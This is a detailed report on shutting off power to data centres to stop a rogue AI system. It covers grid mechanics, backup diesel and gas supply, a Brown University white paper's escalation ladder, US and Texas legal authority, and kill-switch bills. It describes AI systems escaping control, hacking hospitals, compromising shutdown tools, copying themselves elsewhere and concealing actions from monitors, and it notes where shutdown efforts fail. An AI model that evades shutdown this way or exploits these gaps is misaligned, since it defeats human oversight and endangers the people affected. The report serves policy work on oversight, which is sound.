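Two earlier transfers in Dominion's area were less than half the size. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports how many data centres were involved in each.

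| | 10 July 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fault | Surge protector failed on a 230 kV line | High-voltage line malfunctioned | Conductor came loose on a 230 kV line |
| Data centres | About 70 | About 40 | – |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | – | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to recover | About 4 minutes (frequency) | – | Within 9 minutes (supply and demand) |

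If the grid frequency was close to 60 Hz before each event, it rose by about 0.03 Hz for every 1,000 MW of load lost in 2024 and slightly less in 2026. At that rate, deliberately disconnecting one 100 MW data centre would raise it by only about 0.003 Hz, which PJM should be able to manage easily, although the local voltage might still need attention. Shutting down several gigawatts at once would be much more disruptive, so it would be safer to warn the grid operator and disconnect the sites in stages.

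A sudden loss of load is riskier in Texas because its grid is much smaller than the one PJM belongs to and has only limited links to neighbouring grids. In 2025 the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, estimated that it could lose about 2,600 MW of load at once and still keep the frequency below 60.4 Hz. The Virginia loss was about 1,200 MW larger than that.

### Rules to keep data centres connected

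Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. A ride-through rule sets how far the voltage or frequency can move, and for how long, before a site may disconnect. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. It agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. In July 2026, NERC's mandatory reliability standards didn't yet apply to data centres.

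In May 2026, NERC had already issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about data centres and other large computing sites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes this as an urgent call for the industry to take specific steps. The alert sets out seven actions, including modelling how each site behaves, studying its response to faults and recording disturbances in detail, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. In a paper on the draft alert, NERC (2026) presents it as an interim measure while it writes formal standards.

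On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which orders NERC to file its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC supported the work NERC was already doing but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

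In August, NERC (2026) invited comments on three new standards and two revised ones. They cover how new sites are studied and connected, what data and communications grid operators need, and which settings make a site disconnect. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposals had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, which would include most large AI data centres.

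Patel (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first standards would not have prevented the July event by themselves, because they don't set a minimum level of ride-through. NERC expects to add one in 2027.

PJM wants to move sooner. In September, it proposed requiring existing and future sites to stay connected through faults that the grid's breakers clear normally, with a transition plan for existing sites to change their settings (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026). It filed the proposal with FERC on 16 November (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026).

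Texas already has a rule, NOGRR282, that covers voltage and frequency and limits how quickly a site can return to the grid, since thousands of megawatts returning at once could cause a second disturbance. According to Texas RE, a NERC draft white paper recommends the rule as a starting point for the rest of the country. While the rule was still under discussion, E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reported that a site unable to comply could be ordered off the grid until it complied.

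Supporters of data centres objected that redesigning them would cost billions of dollars and take years. That may be true of sites with older equipment or rotary UPSs. But control settings cause some of the problem, and they should be cheaper to change. A presentation from a NERC conference (2026) describes UPS controls that stay connected to the grid as much as possible. After a longer dip, the UPS runs on battery until the grid has been stable for one second, then returns the load to the grid over ten seconds by default.

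Ride-through rules wouldn't interfere with a deliberate shutdown, because a site can't stay connected to a supply that the utility has cut. The data and communications standard could help, since the utility would have a better idea of how the site was likely to respond and whom to call.

### How a utility disconnects one site

If the breakers at a site's connection have remote control, an operator in the utility's control room can disconnect the site. The operator selects a breaker on a screen and confirms the command. Equipment at the substation then sends current to the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker opens. Judging by the Virginia line, the last step takes less than a tenth of a second.

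The operator needs the rest of the time to find the right breakers, check what else they supply, and warn the site and the grid operator. The whole job might take a few minutes with a procedure written in advance, but it could take much longer without one, as it did during the Strasbourg fire.

A large site usually has at least two incoming lines, and the operator has to open the breakers on all of them. If a line serves only the data centre, the utility can open it at either end. If the line also supplies other customers or carries power to another substation, the operator should open the breaker closest to the site to avoid cutting off anyone else.

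Remote control by the utility has an advantage over breakers inside the data centre, because the utility's control network is separate from the data centre operator's. An AI system that had taken over the operator's network would still have to break into the utility's to interfere with the command.

If the remote link doesn't exist or has failed, a crew has to drive to the substation and open the breaker from a local panel. The breaker opens as quickly as it does remotely, but the drive could take minutes or hours. A crew may need to go even after a successful remote cut. A breaker's contacts are usually hidden inside a sealed case, so the crew also opens a disconnect switch, which leaves a visible gap in the circuit. They padlock the switch so that the control room can't restore the supply by mistake.

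Breakers that reclose automatically after a fault, as the Virginia ones did, normally stay open after an operator opens them. Blocking automatic reclosing is still sensible, especially if the order to disconnect came during a storm.

A line can still be live when the breaker at the utility's end is open. Dominion found that one data centre fed current back into the faulty line three times during the July event. The slides don't give the source of the current, which might have been another grid line connected through the site's own switchgear. A crew therefore has to test the line before touching it, and the data centre's own breaker should be open too.

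### How long 48 hours of diesel lasts

Suppose a utility disconnects a site that uses 100 MW, including its cooling. The site has enough diesel generators for the full load and enough fuel for 48 hours. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a large generator might turn 38% of that into electricity:

- 10 kWh × 0.38 = 3.8 kWh of electricity per litre
- 100,000 kW ÷ 3.8 ≈ 26,300 litres an hour
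- 26,300 litres × 48 hours ≈ 1.26 million litres, or about 334,000 US gallons

If the site had 40 generators, as in Argonne National Laboratory's layout for 100 MW of computing, each would need about 31,600 litres, roughly one road tanker's load.

Refuelling can greatly extend the 48 hours. The table assumes full tanks at the start, 30,000 litres per tanker, and deliveries spread evenly through the day.

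| Tanker loads a day | How long the fuel lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 48 hours |
| 5 | 63 hours |
| 10 | 91 hours |
| 20 | 40 days |
| 22 | As long as deliveries continue |

Twenty-two loads a day, almost one an hour, would be hard to arrange at short notice, particularly if a storm or regional blackout had increased demand for diesel. Generators also need maintenance and sometimes break down, so a site might not be able to run on them for 40 days even with enough fuel.

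The operator could instead reduce the load. At 50 MW, the original fuel would last nearly four days, and at 25 MW nearly eight. Generators are less efficient at low load, so the times would be slightly shorter than simple division gives. An AI system that needed only a small part of the site could run even longer if someone turned off the other machines.

Stopping the tankers would therefore leave at least two days of computing. To stop the site sooner, someone has to shut down the generators as well. Each normally has an emergency stop button that keeps the engine off until a person resets it. Ten people taking 30 seconds per generator, as in the earlier example with rack breakers, could press all 40 buttons in two minutes, leaving the computers with only their batteries.

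None of this applies to GPUs without backup power, such as those at Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta.

### Sites that generate their own electricity

Some AI companies build power plants on site rather than wait for a large enough grid connection. The best-known example is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In mid-2025 it had a 150 MW grid connection, and that July the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 gas turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. xAI also installed large batteries. The mix may have changed since.

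Suppose such a site uses 250 MW, with 150 MW from the grid and 100 MW from its turbines. If the utility opens its breakers, the site immediately loses 60% of its supply. The controls might switch off 60% of the load and keep the rest running on the turbines. Alternatively, if the batteries can fill the gap for long enough, the turbines could increase their output to 247 MW and carry almost the whole site. If neither happens fast enough, the turbines will slow down under the extra load and disconnect, leaving only the batteries.

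The turbines might also stop because generators connected to the grid usually have protection that disconnects them when the grid supply fails, so that they don't feed a line that utility workers believe is dead. A site designed to run by itself first disconnects from the utility's line, then keeps running on its own power. A utility would need to know which design a site used to predict what opening its breaker would do.

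Staff can stop a turbine very quickly by closing its fuel valve, but they have to be willing to do it. If they aren't, the gas company could close a valve on the pipeline. The turbines would keep running until the pressure in the remaining pipe fell too low. At 35% efficiency, turbines producing 100 MW need about 286 MW of gas. Natural gas holds roughly 10.5 kWh per cubic metre at normal pressure, so they burn:

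286,000 kW ÷ 10.5 kWh ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 7.6 cubic metres a second

One kilometre of pipe 30 centimetres wide has a volume of about 71 cubic metres. If the pressure can fall from 40 to 20 times atmospheric pressure before the turbines stop, the pipe supplies about 1,400 cubic metres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, which is enough for about three minutes. The turbines could run for longer with a longer or wider pipe, or if they could also burn diesel from a tank.

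Gas turbines therefore make a site less dependent on the electricity utility, but a site without stored fuel may be easier to stop from outside than one with two days of diesel. Stopping it would take two companies instead of one, the electricity utility and the gas company, plus someone to isolate the batteries. The gas company would have to make sure that closing the valve didn't also cut off homes or a public power station. Whether any authority could order both companies to act is a separate legal question.

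## Whether US authorities could order the electricity cut

A utility with remotely controlled breakers could disconnect a data centre within minutes, but it would normally want a lawful order first. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, argues that under current law neither federal nor state officials could quickly cut an AI system's power if the US government concluded that the system had escaped its deployer's control.

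The analysis covers only US authorities and only the sites where companies run finished models. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. The analysis excludes misuse by a person and ordinary malfunctions, because in those cases the authorities have an owner they can order to act.

### Six steps, with the grid last

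Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. In the table, the deployer is the company that puts a model to use, which may not be the company that developed it. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to several companies in one building.

| Step | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer and deployer |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer and cloud provider |
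| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator |
| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect it from the network | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges and the colocation operator |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator and government |

Disconnecting the site from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. At step 4, the data centre's own staff can open the breakers for one row of racks and leave the other tenants' equipment running, and they know where the generators and batteries are. A utility can usually cut off only the whole site, and the backup power then takes over.

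Step 4 may therefore also involve cutting power, with the rack breakers or an emergency switch. At step 6, by contrast, outsiders cut the power without the operator's help. This would be necessary if the operator was unwilling to act, out of reach or compromised. A court order could compel an unwilling operator to act, though it would take time.

Step 5 would require the authorities to reach many private companies, and missing one connection could leave the system online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

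The authorities could ask a judge for an order and send a crew to the substation while the developer was still trying to shut down the model. This would save time if someone had already worked out whom to call.

Cutting the grid supply matters only if the earlier steps fail. The paper gives four ways they could fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has compromised the tools for controlling it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The paper warns against treating a combination of these as unlikely bad luck, since a capable system might try to cause it.

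### The case the researchers have in mind

The paper's example is a moderately dangerous AI system, far from a threat to civilisation. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts taking money from them. The model's original developer can enforce its licence terms but has no technical control over the adapted system or the machines running it.

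The researchers chose this middle case because they think officials might quickly ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. In the middle case, the harm is serious, but an official might still hesitate to break the law to stop it. The hardware is in an identifiable place, so cutting the power could work.

At least four companies have a part in the decision. The developer knows the underlying model, the deployer runs the system, the colocation operator controls the breakers in the building, and the utility controls the supply. If the utility is also one of the victims, it would have a strong reason to help but might not trust its own control network.

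A grid cut would also affect computers that the suspect system wasn't using. In the example, a building with 75 MW of computing could power about 330 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. If the suspect system used ten of them, cutting off the whole building would also stop the other 320 or so, including any that belonged to a hospital. The colocation operator could instead stop just those ten by opening their breakers.

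### Why an order could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty finding the system, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

The authorities could have trouble finding the system even when they know which company deployed it. Utilities identify customers by address and meter, and in a colocation building the utility's customer is normally the operator, so its records may not name the deployer. The authorities would first need the deployer, its cloud provider or its landlord to identify the building and preferably the racks.

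Because of backup power, an order to the utility alone might not stop a data centre for hours or days. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia kept running while disconnected from the grid. An effective order would also have to cover the generators and batteries, which the utility does not own.

The main problem is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), an article about the paper. The article attributes this to power grid rules that don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site and weren't written for the possibility that software in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

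Utilities can commonly disconnect a customer without notice if the wiring on the premises is dangerous, and a fire commander can have the electricity cut to a burning building. Both powers deal with physical danger at the site, which a harmful AI system might not cause.

### Going to court

If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They see disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback at best.

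One possible basis for a lawsuit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm's advisory, explains that people who suffer enough loss or damage from an intrusion can sue under the act. They can seek compensation and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In the paper's example, hundreds of organisations might qualify to sue.

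Federal court rules also allow a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. An order against the deployer might not bind a colocation operator that only rents it space, so it would be safer for the victims' lawyers to name both.

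An order to the operator has a big advantage over one to the utility, because the operator can shut down the right racks and deal with their backup power. With such an order, the court would be making step 4 of the ladder work instead of moving on to step 6.

But it is unclear how the hacking law applies to an AI system acting by itself. Alston & Bird found no cases on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Courts have begun to consider civil claims over autonomous AI activity, including one brought by Amazon. A judge might have to decide within hours whether a company is responsible for something its software did without instructions.

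Getting a court order is also slow compared with how fast software can act. A judge can sometimes rule on an urgent request the same day, but the victims must first realise what is happening, find the site and gather evidence. Heatmap News reports that this could take long enough for the system to copy itself elsewhere.

### What Texas can order

Texas has gone further than most of the country in preparing to disconnect data centres, but for a different purpose. Its law, *S.B. No. 6*, took effect when the governor signed it on 20 June 2025, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas research programme. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that one aim was to avoid a repeat of the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

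The law creates three separate ways to reduce a large customer's demand on the grid.

In the first, the grid operator ERCOT can tell a utility to make large customers either start their backup generators or use less power. This covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. It applies only where the generators can supply at least half of the site's demand and can't export power to the grid. ERCOT must set the point, before or during an energy emergency, at which it may give "reasonable notice", and must use almost all its market-based reserves before giving the order. An AI company could comply by switching to diesel generators and keep all its chips running.

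The second programme applies during firm load shed, when the grid is so short of power that utilities must cut off customers who pay for an uninterrupted supply. Utilities must have a procedure for reducing the load of customers connected at transmission voltage, and any equipment this needs must be in place before the customer connects. The programme covers sites connected after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities. Utilities must consult the customer where feasible, but the law sets no minimum notice. Utility Dive says the programme applies from 75 MW upwards, although that section of the law gives no minimum size.

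The third is voluntary. ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand when it expects an emergency, and must give them at least 24 hours' notice. That is too long to wait when stopping an AI system that might move or do more harm in the meantime.

SB 6 also covers some data centres that draw power directly from an existing power station. When the state commission approves such an arrangement, it can require the data centre to reduce its load during certain events. The commission has up to 180 days to decide, including the time for ERCOT's study, so it would have to set this condition well before any emergency.

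None of these powers lets an official stop a site's generators, and all of them exist to keep the grid reliable. However, the law requires new sites to have a means for a utility to cut their load, and it gives ERCOT information about their backup generation. An emergency shutdown would need both. If another law gave someone the authority to stop an AI system, that person would have a better chance of doing it in Texas than in a state with neither.

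Texas law may already let the governor order a data centre's power cut. The state's disaster statute lists a "cybersecurity event" among the possible causes of a disaster and lets the governor commandeer private property in response, with compensation for the owner. The event must cause, or imminently threaten, widespread or severe damage. An AI system that had broken into utilities and hospitals might meet that test, and the governor's authority over property could extend to the data centre's generators as well as its breakers. On its face, then, the claim that state officials have no quick lawful option looks too strong for Texas. However, nobody seems to have used this authority against a data centre, and the owner would probably challenge it.

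### Federal orders to turn backup generators on

The Energy Department has a faster power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders during an electricity emergency, with or without notice. During a severe winter storm in late January 2026, the department used it to let grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, call on backup generators at data centres. Data centres that run on their own generators leave more grid power for other customers.

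These orders show that federal officials can direct the use of equipment on a data centre's site at short notice. But officials use this authority to have generators turned on, whereas stopping an AI system requires cutting its power.

It is doubtful that the same section could support a shutdown. It covers shortages of electricity, fuel and generating equipment, as well as emergencies from "other causes", which could be read broadly. But the secretary can require only temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. An order to stop delivering power to one customer, or to keep its generators off, doesn't fit that wording easily. A government lawyer might argue that the public interest requires sending the power elsewhere, but there would have to be a real need for it there.

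Section 215A of the same act fits better if the AI system is attacking the grid. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack. The energy secretary can then order owners, users and operators of critical grid equipment to take steps to protect its reliability. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the system's access to utilities might be enough if the system could use it to disrupt the grid. A system that was only stealing from hospitals wouldn't qualify, however much harm it did. It is also uncertain whether software acting without a human's instructions can commit a "malicious act" in the legal sense.

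### PJM's plan and the federal refusal

On 13 August 2026, PJM asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to approve clearer rules for reducing data centres' demand during a shortage. The plan, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, would have let new large customers connect before there was enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. In return, the uncovered part of their load would have been among the first cut in a shortage, even before PJM called on customers already paid to reduce demand, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

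Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would first warn utilities to prepare to reduce demand from large customers, and then instruct them to do it. Each area's share of the reduction would depend on how much new large load it had without matching generation. States and local distribution companies would choose which customers' demand to reduce, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

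The plan would have required utilities to "reduce or transfer" the demand, in the words of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. It didn't require anyone to stop computing, and switching to backup generators would presumably have counted as a transfer.

PJM tried to leave decisions about individual customers to states and utilities. In a summary of an earlier version of its plan, PJM (2026) said it would give them the information they needed to carry out the reductions under state authority. FERC nevertheless rejected most of the plan on 9 October. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commissioners thought it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale sales of electricity but leaves retail sales to the states,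 and a data centre that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer. The commissioners used this reasoning, according to the extract from The Hill in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

The ruling partly supports Colgan and colleagues' view of federal power. The ruling concerned standing rules for choosing which customers lose supply in a shortage, and PJM can still tell utilities to shed load when the grid is in danger. But if a federally regulated grid operator can't get approval to cut off data centres first in a shortage, it would have an even weaker claim to disconnect one because of what its computers were doing. Texas could act more easily because its legislature has authority over retail customers in the state.

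PJM and other grid operators have since filed new proposals with FERC. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new power stations in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs.

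| Power | Who may order what | Purpose | Notice | Effect on backup power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 6: generators or reduced load | ERCOT tells the utility to require one or the other | Energy emergency | "Reasonable notice" | The site can keep running on it |
| SB 6: forced reductions | The utility cuts the site's load | Firm load shed | No minimum | Doesn't stop it |
| SB 6: paid reductions | ERCOT calls on customers that have agreed to take part | Expected emergency | At least 24 hours | Doesn't stop it |
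| Section 202(c) | The energy secretary orders generation, delivery or connections | Electricity emergency | None required | The 2026 orders turned it on |
| PJM's plan, mostly rejected | PJM tells utilities to reduce demand, and states and utilities choose the customers | Supply shortage | A warning, then an instruction | The site could probably have switched to it |

### Asking the operator, or acting first

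Most shutdowns might not need an order. A colocation operator that learned its tenant's system was breaking into hospitals would have good reasons to cut off the racks, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits from victims. Data centre companies already turn off customers' machines when they think it necessary, as CoreWeave did when its cooling failed in November 2026. Many would probably do the same if the FBI called with convincing evidence.

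Colgan and colleagues allow for this, since they turn to the courts only if private firms don't act voluntarily. The practical importance of their argument therefore depends on how often an operator would refuse or take too long to decide. An honest operator might hesitate because it can't see what its tenants are computing and could face claims for cutting off the wrong one. Contracts could reduce that problem by allowing emergency suspensions at the government's request. Even willing companies can be slow, as they were during the Strasbourg fire.

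Officials could also act first and defend the decision in court later. The paper's conclusion concerns what they could do swiftly "within the law", but doubts about an order's legality wouldn't slow the physical shutdown once operators chose to comply. If lives were clearly at stake, a utility's operators might well obey a governor or an energy secretary without waiting for the company's lawyers, and a judge might be reluctant to order the power restored before hearing the evidence.

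An order to cut the electricity is less likely to work in the middle case the researchers describe. The danger would be harder to prove, other tenants would lose service, and the utility might have to pay for the damage if the order were invalid. Officials would also need cooperation from people they couldn't lawfully compel, including whoever knew how to disable the generators. A written government promise to cover the companies' losses might persuade them sooner than a threat, but someone would also need the authority to make that promise.

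### If the system can run elsewhere

All of this assumes that the system can't quickly restart somewhere else. The researchers acknowledge this limit, writing that some AI agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Computing outside US jurisdiction poses a similar problem, because an American judge or governor can't order a foreign utility to cut the power.

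A power cut is more promising against a system that needs many racks of scarce, expensive chips, because fewer sites could run it and the authorities could list them in advance. Every site running the system would still have to receive the order at about the same time. Advance notice would make that harder, though it is sensible when a data centre is helping the grid through a cold evening.

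## Bills and proposals for compulsory shutdown equipment

Several proposals from 2026 would give someone clear authority to stop an AI system or require companies to install the means to do so. They include an amendment to a British cyber security bill, bills in both houses of the US Congress and an executive order in California. Politicians call them all "kill switch" measures, but only the British one expressly covers whole data centres. The American ones deal with AI models and the companies that sell them, and none mentions breakers, generators or batteries.

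### Where each proposal stands

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drew up the British clause with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 more backers, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and one independent. The House of Commons had not considered the clause by 3 June. UK Parliament's *HL Bill 32—Running List 26 August* shows that the bill was in the House of Lords by late August. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers there, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Sobel's clause probably failed or never came to a vote, since Clement-Jones would have had little reason to propose similar powers if the Commons had already adopted it. It is unclear whether the Lords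 accepted his proposal.

The government had resisted earlier amendments about AI. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House in July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its models attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee.

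The Senate bill, S. 5417, is probably the AI Emergency Button Act from the Republican John Kennedy. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate hasn't voted the bill down, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before November's elections as essentially gone. Both US bills will lapse with the current Congress if they haven't passed by 3 January 2027.

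*Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directs a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including whether to require a kill switch for the most advanced models. The order itself creates no power to shut anything down. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar kill-switch requirement in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill would probably go to his successor.

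| | UK amendment | House bill | Senate bill | California order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown | A secretary of state, once regulations grant the power | The homeland security secretary | The developer decides for itself | Nobody yet |
| On what finding | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a security or operational compromise posing a catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | The developer's own judgement | – |
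| Who carries it out | The data centre operator, or officials if the operator breaks the rules | The AI company | The developer | – |
| Building's power | Covers whole data centres but doesn't define "shutdown" | Not mentioned | Concerns the model | Concerns the model |
| Equipment | Yes, through regulations | Technical means of stopping the model | A kill switch | Under study, with independent checks |
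| Drills | Yes, regularly | No | – | – |
| Appeal | High Court, after enforcement action | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | – | – |
| Essential services | No specific protection | The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting them when writing the rules | – | – |

### What an official would have to find

Sobel's clause requires the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe three things: important networks or information systems have been compromised, an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister can act before the catastrophe happens and doesn't have to show that the AI system acted by itself, so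 the clause would also cover a person using AI to attack the power grid.

However, the wording might not cover an unreleased model that escaped during laboratory testing, because "used or deployed" means made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to companies that provide essential services.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates the case when it says that the clause could be the first to define superintelligence in law. The term appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months, and it does not affect when they could order a shutdown.

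The House bill sets a lower bar in some respects. Under US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary may act after finding that any of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or interferes with one
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
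- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is so broad that a coding assistant could arguably meet it by deleting files against instructions, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

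The bill counts incidents only if they occur outside "structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover the event that led to it. The government would have had a decent answer, because the bill describes one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has reached another company's network has left that environment. But lawyers could spend hours on that question while the model was still running. Counting incidents during any test that affects outside systems would remove the doubt.

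### Matching the order to whoever holds the switch

An order is useful only if the company that receives it can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues sort shutdown methods by level in a November 2026 briefing and call the party with technical control at each level the "intervention owner". This party may not be the company that developed or owns the AI system. Officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

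The table applies this test to the two proposals that would let a government order a shutdown.

| What has to stop | Who controls it | UK amendment | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's access to a model | The AI company | Not directly | Yes |
| A model on the AI company's servers | The AI company and any cloud provider | Yes, if a UK data centre "uses or deploys" it | Yes, if the company is large enough |
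| An adapted copy that a smaller firm runs | That firm and its landlord | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
| Power to the racks | The data centre operator | Yes | No |
| Generators and batteries | The data centre operator | Probably, if the regulations include them | No |
| Grid supply | The utility | Not expressly | No |

The House bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. These criteria describe a leading AI developer and exclude most data centre landlords and utilities, and probably the medium-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example. The order would go to the model's original developer, which couldn't stop the adapted copy.

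The secretary could change the definition of a covered company by rule, and would have to review it every year. A rule that added data centre operators might not survive a court challenge, because Congress wrote the definition around companies that supply AI. Naming the operators in the bill would be safer.

The British clause has the opposite weakness, because it lets the government shut down a data centre but not order a developer abroad to switch off one customer. If a dangerous system running in Virginia attacked British hospitals over the internet, a minister could close every data centre in London without stopping it. ITPro's article argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

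### Equipment, drills and the restart

The British clause is the only one of the four that would require operators to hold regular emergency exercises. Regulations under it would also have to cover the equipment needed to carry out an order and a secure channel for receiving it. Failure to comply would be an offence, and the minister, or someone the minister chose, could then receive powers to close the premises and turn the systems off.

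Exercises would deal with much of what went wrong during the Strasbourg fire. But the clause sets no time limit for a shutdown, and without one a drill doesn't prove much. The regulations could require, for example, that an operator stop all AI computing within five minutes of an authenticated order and keep every source of power disconnected until the minister lifts the order.

The House bill requires the AI company to act "as soon as practicable" and to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the system did, which is a reason to try a software shutdown before cutting the power. The company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the secretary must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or a review of the system's data. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

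A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one with $50 billion a year. The secretary could impose the penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might be faster.

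Under the House bill, appeals wouldn't delay a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The British clause would let the High Court cancel or change the requirements or award compensation, but it mentions this right only where officials have used their enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the original order would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

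The proposals give less attention to restarting than to shutdown. The British regulations would have to require an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat before a data centre could resume work. The House bill doesn't specify when an order ends or who decides that the system is safe.

Neither proposal does much for people who depend on the machines. The House bill at least directs the secretary to consider moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital could then keep using its software while the newest model was off, but only if the servers running the older model still had power. An operator would have to plan for this before choosing which breakers to open.

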